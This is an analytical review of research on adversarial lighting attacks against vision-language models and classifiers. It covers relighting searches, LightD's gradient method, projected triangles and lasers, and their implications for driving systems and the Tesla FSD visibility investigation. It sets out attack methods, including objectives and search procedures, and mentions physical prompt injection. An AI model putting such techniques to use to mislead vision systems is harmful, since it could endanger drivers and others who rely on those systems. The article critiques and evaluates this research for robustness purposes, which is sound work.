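The search lowered every score below its level under random lamps, although it never used the VLMs' language models. Some of the encoder weaknesses it found therefore appear to affect the text that a VLM writes.

How much of the loss comes from random lamps and how much from the search varies a lot by model and task. LLaVA-1.6 lost 14 points on VQA to random lamps and 7 more to the search, but on captions it lost 2.9 points to random lamps and 7.6 more to the search. OpenFlamingo lost only 5 points on VQA to random lamps and another 21 to the search. On average, the six models lost 9.5 points on VQA to random lamps and a further 13.3 to the search.

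Small differences in the VQA scores may be due to chance. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests rounding or a test of about 100 questions. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Comparing answers to the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, but LLaVA-1.6's further drop of 7 points would still be weak evidence by itself.

VLMs with a more resistant encoder didn't lose less on VQA, so the encoder doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. EVA-CLIP lost 14 points on classification, while OpenAI's CLIP lost 42. But the two VLMs with EVA-CLIP lost 21 and 24 points on VQA, about the same as the four with CLIP, which lost 20 to 26.

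One possible reason is that classification and question answering need different information. An encoder can match a picture to "dog" even after losing the details needed to say what the dog is holding. Zero-shot classification also uses a single embedding for the whole picture, while most VLMs pass many patch embeddings to the language model. An encoder's accuracy at classifying relit images may therefore be a poor guide to how well a VLM built on it answers questions about them.

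Liu and colleagues tested each VLM only on pictures from its own type of encoder, so their results don't show whether sharing an encoder matters. The relit pictures may simply be harder for every model. One way to check would be to show LLaVA the pictures from the EVA-CLIP search, and BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP the pictures from the CLIP search. If each VLM did clearly worse on the pictures found using its own type of encoder, a weakness specific to that encoder would be the best explanation.

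The VLMs in these tests date from 2023 and early 2024. Lighting found by a search against the public encoder might cause fewer errors in a newer model such as Qwen3-VL, whose encoder had further training.

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2026) describes a black-box attack on agents that navigate buildings by following written instructions. The attack changes the indoor lighting and requires no access to the agent's encoder or knowledge of its internal workings.

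### Whether larger models resist better

Liu and colleagues suggest that models with more parameters may be slightly more resistant, and their classification results fit this. The ViT-B/16 encoder, with roughly 90 million parameters, lost 51 points; the two ViT-L/14 encoders, with about 300 million each, lost 34 and 42; and EVA-CLIP, with about a billion, lost 14.

But the four encoders come from four teams, which used different training images and, in EVA-CLIP's case, different training techniques. The two ViT-L/14 encoders are the same size, but their losses differed by 8 points, so something other than size matters. Size may matter too, since the gap between the smallest and largest encoders is much wider than 8 points, but the comparison can't show how much of that gap comes from size.

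The evidence from the VLMs is more mixed. On VQA, the two models with 7 billion parameters lost 20 and 21 points, slightly less than most of the smaller models. On captions, LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, lost 14.9 points, more than both versions of BLIP-2 (14.2 and 13.0) and InstructBLIP (13.3). Only OpenFlamingo lost more (16.3).

Liu and colleagues also cite InstructBLIP as a larger model that lost less on VQA, but it has 4.1 billion parameters, the same as one of the BLIP-2 models, and lost three points more than that model.

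A fairer test would use encoders of several sizes from one family, trained on the same images in the same way. It should also report losses under random lighting separately, because a fixed number of search rounds might work less well against some encoders than others.

### LightD

*Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LightD, a second attack that uses IC-Light, with far more control over the light. LightD describes the lighting with a reference picture, which starts as a smooth blend from one colour to another. GPT-4o chooses the two colours and the direction of the light based on the photograph. A program draws the blend, and IC-Light relights the photograph as if the blend were its background.

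LightD then improves this starting point in two stages. The first adjusts the two colours and a weight that sets how much of the blend the starting colour fills. With red, green and blue values for each colour, that makes seven numbers. Writing them together as $\theta$, each step is

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta J\big)$$

The attack is designed to increase $J$, which combines the target model's error on the correct text with the similarity between the relit picture and the original, as measured by another CLIP model. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ shows whether raising each number in $\theta$ would increase or decrease $J$. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every number moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$.

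The second stage treats the reference picture's pixels in the same way. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has almost 800,000 colour values, so the attack can now change far more than the seven numbers it had before. At each step, it resizes the picture to several resolutions and adds up their gradients, which stops the pattern from depending on one exact size. Using five sizes instead of one made the attack considerably stronger, lowering the final CIDEr score of BLIP-2's captions from 0.954 to 0.811.

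An attacker needs full access to the target model to calculate these gradients, which also have to pass through IC-Light. Liu and colleagues call IC-Light non-differentiable, meaning that gradients can't pass through it. But Yang and colleagues use such gradients, so the real obstacle may be the computing power and memory needed.

They tested 1,000 images from each dataset. The COCO results are below. CIDEr can exceed 1 here because the usual software multiplies the score by ten.

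| Model | CIDEr: original → LightD | VQA accuracy (%): original → LightD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap | 1.094 → 0.211 | not tested |
| BLIP | 1.355 → 0.502 | 86.5 → 58.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 1.330 → 0.811 | 56.75 → 40.31 |

Most of the drop in BLIP-2's CIDEr score came from the second stage, which adjusts the pixels of the reference picture. That stage alone lowered the score to 0.868, accounting for 89% of the full drop, while adjusting only the colours and weight lowered it to 1.136. GPT-4o's advice made little difference. With random starting colours, the final score was 0.829 instead of 0.811.

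This weakens LightD as evidence about lighting. A blend of two colours resembles light from coloured lamps, but an attack that can change every pixel of the reference picture can add fine patterns that no ordinary lamp would cast, and IC-Light may turn them into small changes all over the photograph. The first-stage result, 1.136, is therefore the better guide to what plausible light might do. Even that figure has no random baseline, because Yang and colleagues don't report a score for pictures relit with the starting colours and no further adjustment. It is unclear how much of the drop from 1.330 came from relighting alone.

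Simple colour edits harmed BLIP-2 nearly as much as LightD did. SemanticAdv, an older attack that shifts hue and saturation, lowered its CIDEr to 0.835 and its VQA accuracy to 42.9%. On DAQUAR, which asks questions about indoor scenes, SemanticAdv did more damage than LightD (6.9% against 8.5% accuracy). LightD was clearly more harmful to BLIP's COCO captions, where SemanticAdv lowered CIDEr only to 0.840. Much of the effect on BLIP-2 may come from changed colours, whether or not they look like light.

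The scoring may also exaggerate the harm, since CIDEr gives a caption no credit for correctly mentioning the new light. Similarly, if a white car looks red in the relit picture and nothing else in the scene shows that the light is red, "red" is a reasonable answer to a question about the car's colour, but it counts as an error.

### Do the pictures still look natural?

The measurements only weakly support both papers' description of their pictures as natural. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate naturalness on a four-point scale, and the original photographs averaged 3.65. Pictures relit with lighting found by the search scored between 2.11 and 2.17, slightly better than the shadow attack on three encoders and equal to it on the fourth.

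Random lamps had already lowered the naturalness rating to between 2.24 and 2.56, so most of the drop came from the relighting, and the search lowered the rating only slightly further. GPT-4o is also an odd judge for this test because it is itself a VLM, and unfamiliar lighting may affect its ratings as well as the answers of the models under test. Ratings from people would be more convincing.

Yang and colleagues measured picture quality with NIQE, a formula that compares a picture's statistics with those of clean photographs and is supposed to give better pictures lower scores. In the BLIP-2 caption test on COCO, the attacked pictures scored 8.35 and the original photographs 9.52. This is more likely because IC-Light's smooth output happens to suit the formula than because the attack made real photographs look more natural. In the BLIP caption test, on pictures from the same dataset, the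 score rose from 5.79 for the originals to 9.78 after the attack.

Using GPT-4o to suggest the lighting in LightD doesn't guarantee natural lighting either. Yang and colleagues say its suggestions fit what people would expect to see, but in their prompt they ask for colours and a direction that "effectively obscure the details in the image", and they suggest dark colours such as black.

A more serious concern is that relighting may change what the picture shows. One photograph doesn't contain enough information to relight it with certainty, as *SyncLight* (2026) points out about relighting in general. For example, a grey patch could be white paint in shadow or grey paint in full light, and these would look different under a new lamp. The software has to guess, and some of its guesses will alter an object's colour, material or outline.

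IC-Light has known problems of this kind. Yang and colleagues avoided its standard text and background modes because those modes changed the scenery behind the subject. They say their own mode changes only the light, and support this with example pictures. *Lux Post Facto* (2025), a paper on a competing method, reports visible artifacts and imprecise lighting from IC-Light in its comparisons. Researchers with a rival method may pick unflattering examples, but these flaws are consistent with IC-Light's measured errors.

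A search makes this problem worse because it favours relighting errors that lower the model's score. If IC-Light distorts the main object in one of every hundred relit images, a random test would rarely include a distorted image, but a search through 4,000 lightings would produce about 40. The search would tend to select these because the object no longer looks like itself. If a dog's face has become catlike, a model that answers "cat" is marked wrong even though it has described the new image correctly. ITA's penalty for visual change should remove some of these cases, but how many depends on the penalty's strength.

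Under random lamps, this objection applies to few pictures. EVA-CLIP still named the correct object in 93% of the randomly relit pictures, so the object must have remained recognizable in nearly all of them. OpenCLIP scored only 71% under lamps drawn from the same ranges. Unrecognizable objects could explain a few points of its loss, but most of it must come from OpenCLIP's weaker ability to recognize objects in relit pictures.

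That reasoning doesn't extend to the lamps found by search, because a separate search produced each encoder's pictures. Showing EVA-CLIP the pictures that made OpenCLIP fail would be a simple first check. Asking people to name the object in each relit picture would be better, but neither paper reports doing so. Relighting every photograph with a pattern that matches its original lighting would also help, because the light would be nearly the same and any lost accuracy would come from IC-Light's redrawing.

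## Patterns of light projected into real scenes

Shining light on a real object avoids the main problem with relighting software, which may alter the object along with the lighting. Researchers tested older image classifiers this way for years before anyone tried it on VLMs, often with traffic signs as targets.

### Attacks on older classifiers

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used an office projector to cast patterns onto a stop sign, which they had calculated to stop four neural networks from recognizing it. In a dim lecture hall (120 lux), three of the networks missed the sign in more than 99% of video frames. The attack worked less well as the hall got brighter. The projector added about 800 lux of white light, which is nearly seven times the light in the dim hall but about 4% of the 18,000 lux of a sunny day.

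The success of a projected-light attack also depends on the surface. In *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan used a projector to make classifiers mistake four objects for specific other things. They succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts, including all 16 on a cardigan but only four on a mug and three on a teddy bear. Shiny surfaces and strong colours limit how much projected light can change what the camera records. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists surface material, colour saturation and scene brightness as limits on light attacks in general.

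Other groups used simpler light. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues misled a classifier on 95% of 1,000 photographs with a simulated beam, and in 77% of outdoor tests with a real laser pointer on a stop sign. *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used reflected sunlight, so the attack works in daylight. Most of its simulated shapes succeeded on about 99% of images, and the real reflections succeeded on 81% of 48 photographs of printed pictures.

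In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used shadows instead of projected light. Simulated triangular shadows caused two traffic-sign classifiers to misclassify 98% and 90% of the test images. In an outdoor video of a 25 mph sign under a real shadow, a classifier misclassified all 220 frames, 96% of them as a 35 mph sign.

In the laser, reflection and shadow attacks, a few numbers define the light, and the attacker searches for values that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The same method works on CLIP because its zero-shot classification also gives every label a probability.

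### A small coloured triangle

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) extended projected-light attacks to VLMs. The method, MSLA, uses one small triangle of coloured light described by nine numbers: two for position, one for size, three for shape and three for colour.

A genetic search chooses the numbers. It starts with 50 random triangles, favours those that mislead the model most, mixes their numbers to make new triangles and randomly alters a few. It stops after 200 generations, or earlier if the model no longer ranks the correct label first. *Adversarial Laser Spot* had already used a genetic search to attack classifiers with laser light.

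The search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(p_{\text{correct}} + \epsilon\big) - H(p)$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability of the correct label and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. $H(p)$, the entropy, is larger when the model spreads its probability over many labels. The best triangles therefore make the correct label unlikely and leave the model undecided among the others.

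The triangle must fit inside a circle whose radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side. The largest triangle that fits in a circle of radius $r$ has an area of about $1.3\,r^2$, so the triangle can cover at most about 4% of a 640-by-480-pixel picture.

MSLA may be the first physical attack on VLMs to use projected light. Zhao and colleagues call it the first physical attack on VLMs, which is too broad because *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* had already appeared in January 2026. That paper describes attacks that mislead VLMs with text placed in the scene, with success rates above 80% in real-world tests.

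### Results on edited photographs

Zhao and colleagues first drew the triangles on the 300 COCO photographs from the ITA tests. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Original | ITA | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 51 | 11 |

MSLA lowered accuracy more than ITA on every encoder while changing far less of the picture. But MSLA could try up to 10,000 candidates per picture, compared with 4,000 for ITA, and ITA was also penalized for changing the picture's appearance. Zhao and colleagues don't report accuracy under randomly chosen triangles, so it is unclear how much of MSLA's effect depends on the search.

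One comparison in the paper is hard to explain. When the search minimized the logarithm of the correct label's probability instead of the probability itself, accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower on three encoders and 3 points lower on the fourth. Taking a logarithm doesn't change how the triangles rank, and the selection method Zhao and colleagues describe depends only on the ranking, so the two versions should have done about equally well. Either results vary a lot from run to run, or the versions differed in some way the paper doesn't describe.

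The team then showed pictures found by attacking the encoders to whole VLMs, and GPT-4 judged the output.

| VLM | VQA: original → MSLA | Captions: original → MSLA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 68 → 24 | 78.6 → 56.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 64 → 26 | 72.1 → 56.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, 3B | 45 → 3 | 70.2 → 41.7 |
| BLIP-2, 3.4B | 63 → 6 | 75.1 → 53.9 |
| BLIP-2, 4.1B | 54 → 10 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| InstructBLIP, 4.1B | 68 → 15 | 76.5 → 59.4 |

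Zhao and colleagues suggest that VQA suffers more than captioning because it depends more on precise visual detail. The scoring could also explain the difference. If the judge gives partial credit for captions, a caption with one wrong object can still get much of the credit, while a short VQA answer is usually marked either right or wrong.

The lowest VQA scores, 3% for OpenFlamingo and 6% for one version of BLIP-2, are surprising. At least some of the questions are yes-or-no questions, and a model that saw nothing should get about half of those right. If they made up a fifth of the test, guessing on these alone would earn about 10%. The triangles may have misled the models, or the models may have stopped giving usable answers. Testing the same models without images would help to tell which happened.

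In the published examples, a model describes a swan as a kite and a tyre as a pink umbrella. Another answers that there are "about 100 bears" in a picture of three. The kite and the umbrella may be descriptions of the bright coloured triangle added to the picture, which looks much like either, rather than invented objects, though the model still fails to mention the swan. Duan and colleagues found something similar with lasers. A simulated beam made their classifier more likely to report things such as candles and volcanoes, apparently because the beam looked like part of one.

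### Light or a translucent sticker?

In the edited photographs, the triangle is a half-opaque patch of colour. Zhao and colleagues don't print their blending rule, but they say that the opacity $\alpha$ controls the colour's "cover intensity". The usual rule is

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\,C$$

where $I$ is the original pixel value, $C$ is the triangle's colour and $\alpha$ is 0.5. At an opacity of 1 the colour replaces the picture completely, as Wang and colleagues say of their own simulated reflections.

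Projected light follows a different rule. Gnanasambandam and colleagues write what the camera records at a point $x$ as

$$g(x) = V(x)\,z(x) + b(x)$$

Here $z$ is the light from the projector, $b$ is what the camera would record from the room's light alone, and $V$ describes how the surface reflects each colour. *SPAA* (2020), another projector attack, likewise adds the projector's light to the light already in the scene. At a fixed exposure, projected light can therefore make a point brighter but never darker.

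If the triangle is pure red and falls on a white swan with stored values of 240 for red, green and blue, the overlay changes them to about 248, 120 and 120. Halving a stored value means about 78% less light, so the overlay has removed most of the green and blue light, which no red lamp can do. A real lamp would raise red to 255 and leave the others at 240, making the spot a faint pink. A camera on automatic exposure could make the spot look redder, but it would do so by darkening the whole picture.

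The overlay has the opposite problem on dark objects. It raises the red value of a spot on a black computer mouse from 20 to about 138. A lamp would have to make the spot about 70 times as bright in red as it was under the room's light to match that.

The overlay also fades any pattern inside the triangle, because it halves every difference in pixel value there. Real light of one colour brightens pale and dark stripes on a matt surface in the same proportion, so it mostly preserves the pattern unless it is strong enough to cause clipping.

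The digital attack is therefore closer to a translucent sticker than a beam of light. Its success rate was low at opacities below 0.3, rose sharply at 0.5 and levelled off towards 0.7. Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise with their overlays and attribute it to the colour covering more of the picture. That fits the sticker comparison, but the digital attack's success rate could also have risen because a more opaque triangle looks more like a kite.

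Several of the older attacks used more realistic simulations. Duan and colleagues added the laser's colour to the pixel values and clipped the result. Zhong and colleagues multiplied lightness by 0.43, the average they measured in photographs of real shadows. Lovisotto and colleagues photographed colours projected onto their actual sign and found that most came out reddish.

A more accurate simulation can make projected attacks succeed much more often. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake a book for 15 other things, and succeeded for 10 of them using their full model of the projector and the surface. With a simpler colour correction from *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), they succeeded for only three. Repeating the MSLA search with added light instead of an overlay would show how much of the damage in digital tests depends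 on covering the object.

### The physical tests

Zhao and colleagues also projected triangles onto real household objects, after limiting the search to colours they had recorded with the camera. They filmed each scene for about 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. With the triangle projected, one VLM described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". Others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The models had described the same scenes correctly without the triangle.

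These examples are good evidence that a small patch of real light can change a VLM's answer, but they don't show how often it does. The team picked out frames with wrong captions and reports no success rate for captions or questions.

For zero-shot classification, the paper reports the percentage of mislabeled frames for individual examples, but not an overall average or the number of objects tested. A six-second video at 30 frames per second has 180 frames, but with a fixed camera and a still object they are almost the same picture, so the video is closer to one trial than to 180.

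Zhao and colleagues also did not include a control with a plain white light or a randomly chosen triangle. Duan and colleagues warn that when any wrong label counts as a success, ordinary variation in the scene may have caused the error instead of the attack. Zhao and colleagues also do not report how bright the rooms were, although room light largely determined whether the stop-sign projections worked. Lovisotto and colleagues tested each network on at least 3,438 frames, at distances of up to 12 metres and in several levels of light.

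The encoders also ranked differently in the physical test. In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP had the lowest accuracy (11%) and EVA-CLIP the highest (36%). With real light, Zhao and colleagues report that the triangle fooled some models, including EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP, more often than others, including OpenAI's CLIP.

With so few objects, the reversal could be due to chance. The search also produces a separate triangle for each model, so some models may have faced a brighter triangle or an easier object. Or OpenAI's CLIP may perform badly when an overlay covers part of an object but fairly well when a lamp adds light to it. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right, or whether OpenAI's CLIP is safer in practice. But the results are a good reason not to use the digital scores to predict which model would do best under real light. Showing every model the same objects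 under the same set of triangles would be a much better test.

### What the attention maps can prove

To explain the errors, Zhao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to a label. Researchers often call the result an attention map. The calculation is

$$M_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_{k,c}\,A_k\Big)$$

$A_k$ shows where in the picture the encoder's feature $k$ is active. The weight $w_{k,c}$ measures how much the score of label $c$ would rise if that feature became stronger. Places where helpful features are active show up as hot.

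In one digital example, the hot area in OpenCLIP's map moved from a banana to the wheel of a cart, and the label changed to "bicycle". In another, Meta-CLIP's hot area moved from a bed to the wall behind it, and the label changed to "kite". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the triangle attracts and disrupts the models' attention.

The word "attracts" doesn't fit the first example very well, because the hot area ended up on a real wheel. The triangle may instead have weakened the evidence for the banana, leaving the wheel as the strongest clue. Wang and colleagues give a similar interpretation of their own Grad-CAM maps, saying the painted shapes suppress the areas the model had relied on.

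A more basic problem is that the weights depend on the label. A map for "bicycle" would probably highlight the wheel even in the unaltered photograph. Zhao and colleagues don't say which label they used for each map. If they used the model's top choice, the hot area could move simply because the label changed. The same applies to the physical tests, where the maps shifted for the models that often made errors under the light and stayed much the same for OpenAI's CLIP. If the maps follow the label, they would shift this way whatever caused the error. Drawing maps for both "banana" and "bicycle", before and after adding the triangle, would remove the ambiguity.

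A map only shows which areas support a label, so finding out why the triangle works requires changing the triangle. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by moving a shape around a picture and recording the classifier's confidence at each position. Confidence fell most when the shape was on or around the main object, roughly the area highlighted by the map of the unaltered picture. For MSLA, a grey triangle of the same size and opacity would test whether covering the object is enough, and a coloured triangle on an empty part of the background would test whether the model mistakes it for a kite.

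## Consequences for driving

When lighting causes a VLM in a car to make an error, the consequences depend on what the VLM controls and what can correct the error before the car acts on it. Tests on recorded drives show that darkness and excess brightness can make a model plan worse paths. The evidence from real roads is more limited. It mostly concerns glare, fog and dust, and comes from a system that may not contain a VLM.

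### What the VLM controls

The simplest job for a VLM in a driving system is to describe the scene or answer questions about it, as in the DriveBench tests. If lighting causes an error here, the result is a false sentence, which does harm only if a person or another program relies on it. A VLM can also advise a separate planner. DriveVLM, for example, pairs a VLM that reasons slowly in words with a faster system that can keep up with traffic. In the most direct arrangement, the VLM itself writes the car's path as a list of positions for the next few seconds.

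Most VLMs that plan the whole path are closed commercial products (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *RoboDriveVLM*), so outside tests mainly cover research models. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 is probably closer to use in production cars than most of these. It can both plan a path and answer questions. Mammen and colleagues included it in their glare tests because of its production-oriented design, but they tested its answers, not the paths it planned.

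Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is in use on public roads and relies on cameras alone. In its published documents, the US regulator describes FSD's sensors and driver warnings but doesn't say whether the software includes a VLM.

### From a dark picture to a wrong path

Liao and colleagues tested path planning on nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. They used software to darken or brighten the pictures at three levels of severity, and also simulated snow, fog, rain and motion blur. Each condition covers 250 stretches of driving and about 5,900 frames. (The paper gives 5,689 frames, but its totals and scores fit 5,869.)

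One of the models was the researchers' own rebuild of DriveVLM. It receives pictures from the front camera and the car's positions over the last two seconds, and works in three stages. It first describes the scene and lists the important objects, then assesses how those objects affect the car, and finally chooses a manoeuvre and writes out the path. Each stage receives the text from the stages before it. If darkness hides a stopped van, the description may leave the van out, the assessment may treat the lane as free, and the model may plan to keep its speed. The last stage also receives the pictures and could in principle correct the mistake, but these are the same dark pictures that hid the van.

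The first measure is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. With $\hat p_t$ as the planned position after $t$ seconds and $p_t$ as the recorded one, the error for a frame is

$$D = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert$$

and the score is the average over all frames. The second measure is the collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would hit something, again averaged over one, two and three seconds. In the usual version of this test, a program places an outline of the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

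The table gives results for the DriveVLM rebuild and for a camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM, the team's own model, which outputs the path without the earlier stages.

| Lighting | DriveVLM rebuild: distance (m) | DriveVLM rebuild: collisions (%) | RoboDriveVLM, cameras only: distance (m) | RoboDriveVLM, cameras only: collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
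| Dark, easy | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Dark, medium | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Dark, hard | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Bright, easy | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bright, medium | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Bright, hard | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The hardest settings nearly doubled the DriveVLM rebuild's collision rate, but the harm did not rise steadily with severity. Most of the increase in the dark came at the easiest level, and the medium level was slightly less harmful than the easiest. The easiest brightening did no harm. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM got worse at every step, with a large jump at the hardest dark level. Adding lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and radar didn't prevent that jump. The version with all three sensors had a collision rate of 0.46% in the hardest dark setting, up from 0.14%, even though Liao and colleagues had left its lidar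 data undamaged.

These percentages represent few events. For the DriveVLM rebuild, the collision rate at three seconds rose from 0.59% to 1.14% in the hardest dark setting, or from about 35 frames to 67. Each stretch of driving supplies around 23 frames, and neighbouring frames show almost the same situation, so a few difficult stretches could account for the whole increase. The difference between 0.49% and 0.47% is almost certainly too small to mean anything. The dark levels (0.2, 0.6 and 0.8) are also settings in an image-editing program rather than exposure values, so they are hard to match to real night conditions.

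The rebuild isn't a good guide to the original DriveVLM either. It uses a different language model and less training data, and Liao and colleagues could train only its last stage because nuScenes has no labels for the other two.

### Which models cope better

To compare models, Liao and colleagues divide each collision rate by the same model's rate on the original pictures, and add a penalty for outputs that aren't valid paths:

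$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{C_{\text{damaged}}}{C_{\text{original}}}\left(1+\frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{N}\right)$$

$C$ is a collision rate, $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid outputs, and $N$ is the number of frames. The penalty has little effect under changed lighting because the DriveVLM rebuild produced at most 11 invalid outputs in any run. The rebuild's MCC in the hardest dark setting is 0.54/0.29, or about 186%.

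Liao and colleagues conclude from this measure that the language-based models are more robust than UniAD, a driving system without a language model. Averaged over the three dark levels, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.13% to 0.35%, an MCC of 269%. The rate for the team's rebuild of OpenEMMA went from 0.58% to 0.55%, an MCC of 96%. But UniAD had a lower collision rate in the dark than the rebuilds of OpenEMMA or DriveVLM (0.50%). OpenEMMA does well on the ratio because its collision rate was already high in good light. A passenger would care about the collision rate in the dark, and the language-based models had no general advantage there.

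Liao and colleagues also blame step-by-step reasoning for the weaker results of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, since a mistake in an early step can spread to later ones. That is plausible, but the darkness results don't support it. Averaged over the three dark levels, the collision rate rose by about 73% in the DriveVLM rebuild and about 72% in the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, which doesn't reason in steps.

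OpenEMMA probably makes little use of the image, since its distance error was between 1.07 and 1.11 metres for every kind and level of image corruption. It also receives the car's speed and curvature (how sharply it is turning) over the last five seconds. Most recorded drivers carried on as before, so a model can ignore the image and still score fairly well by assuming that the car will do the same, except when the driver brakes. This assumption resembles the "going ahead" answers in DriveBench.

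OpenEMMA's method also shows how a small misreading can turn into a large error. It predicts the car's future speed and curvature, and a formula adds these up into a path. If the curvature is wrong by $\delta$ and the speed is a steady $s$, the sideways error after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$e(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,(s\,t)^2$$

Suppose a shadow makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 200 metres, so that $\delta$ is 0.005 per metre. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the planned path is half a metre off after one second and 4.4 metres off after three, more than the width of a lane.

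Errors of the same size can also be harmless or dangerous depending on their direction. In the hardest dark setting, the DriveVLM rebuild's position after three seconds was on average 0.42 metres further from the recorded one than with the original pictures. If the extra error is along the road, a car at 50 km/h arrives 0.03 seconds early or late. If it is towards a cyclist, it could cause a crash. The distance measure scores both errors the same, and also penalizes a model for braking sensibly where the human driver didn't.

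### Benchmarks with more sensors and real weather

The Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB), published in 2026, covers scenes outside orderly traffic and degrades the input in 20 ways, including changes in lighting, weather, blocked views and sensor faults. According to Mammen and colleagues, it scores the model's decision and the quality of its reasoning, and shows that VLMs can still give plausible answers when the picture is degraded. Scoring the reasoning helps because a model can reach the right decision for the wrong reason, such as slowing down for a car that isn't there. Mammen and colleagues followed USB's approach when they created their own glare.

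*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses drives recorded by day and night in real fog, rain, sleet and snow, as well as in normal weather. Each scene has matching camera, lidar and radar data. The benchmark shows the lidar and radar readings as overhead pictures so that ordinary VLMs can take them as input. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, based on about 1,300 test frames. VLMs wrote the questions, and people with doctoral-level training checked them against the sensor data and the car's actual path.

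Some of the questions ask whether a given sensor shows an object fully, partly or not at all. A car would need to make a similar judgement before warning its driver that the camera was failing. On the camera questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 48.8% correctly and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.8%. If the three answers were equally common, guessing would give about 33%. "Partly" is a matter of judgement, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped write the labels, which may have raised its score.

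When visibility was poor, the models were much better at choosing a cautious action than at identifying the danger or judging whether a path was safe. Twelve of the 15 ready-made models scored above 90% on choosing cautious actions. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 99.6% on that task but only 42.5% on judging paths. Yan and colleagues conclude that models recognize the need for caution without identifying what is risky. A simpler explanation is that the cautious option is nearly always correct in this part of the test, so a model could score well by choosing it every time. A car driven by such a model would brake for shadows and risk being hit from behind.

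ObsDriveBench's results by weather combine day and night scenes, so they can't isolate the effect of darkness. Yan and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DriveBench with original and artificially darkened versions of the same pictures. Darkness lowered its accuracy from 42.8% to 36.2% on perception and from 46.2% to 40.4% on planning, but left it at 60.5% on the car's own behaviour. Darkness reduced perception accuracy more than simulated fog, rain or snow did.

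The model was also tested on real night scenes from another set of driving questions. Using only the camera, it answered 64.2% correctly at night and 55.9% in rain. Without a daytime score for the same places, these figures don't show how much darkness reduced accuracy.

### The Tesla investigation

The best-documented road incidents involve Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in which Teslas with FSD switched on had entered areas where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

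By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's replies also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

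Tesla began developing an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare on its cameras. This presumably means that the software uses raw sensor readings instead of processed images. That could preserve some detail that ordinary image processing clips to white, but it couldn't restore detail where the sensor is saturated. As of March, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had introduced the change or which cars had it.

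The investigation is more relevant to glare than to ordinary darkness. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and notes that headlights may compensate for darkness. The documents don't show how many of the nine crashes involved glare rather than fog or dust.

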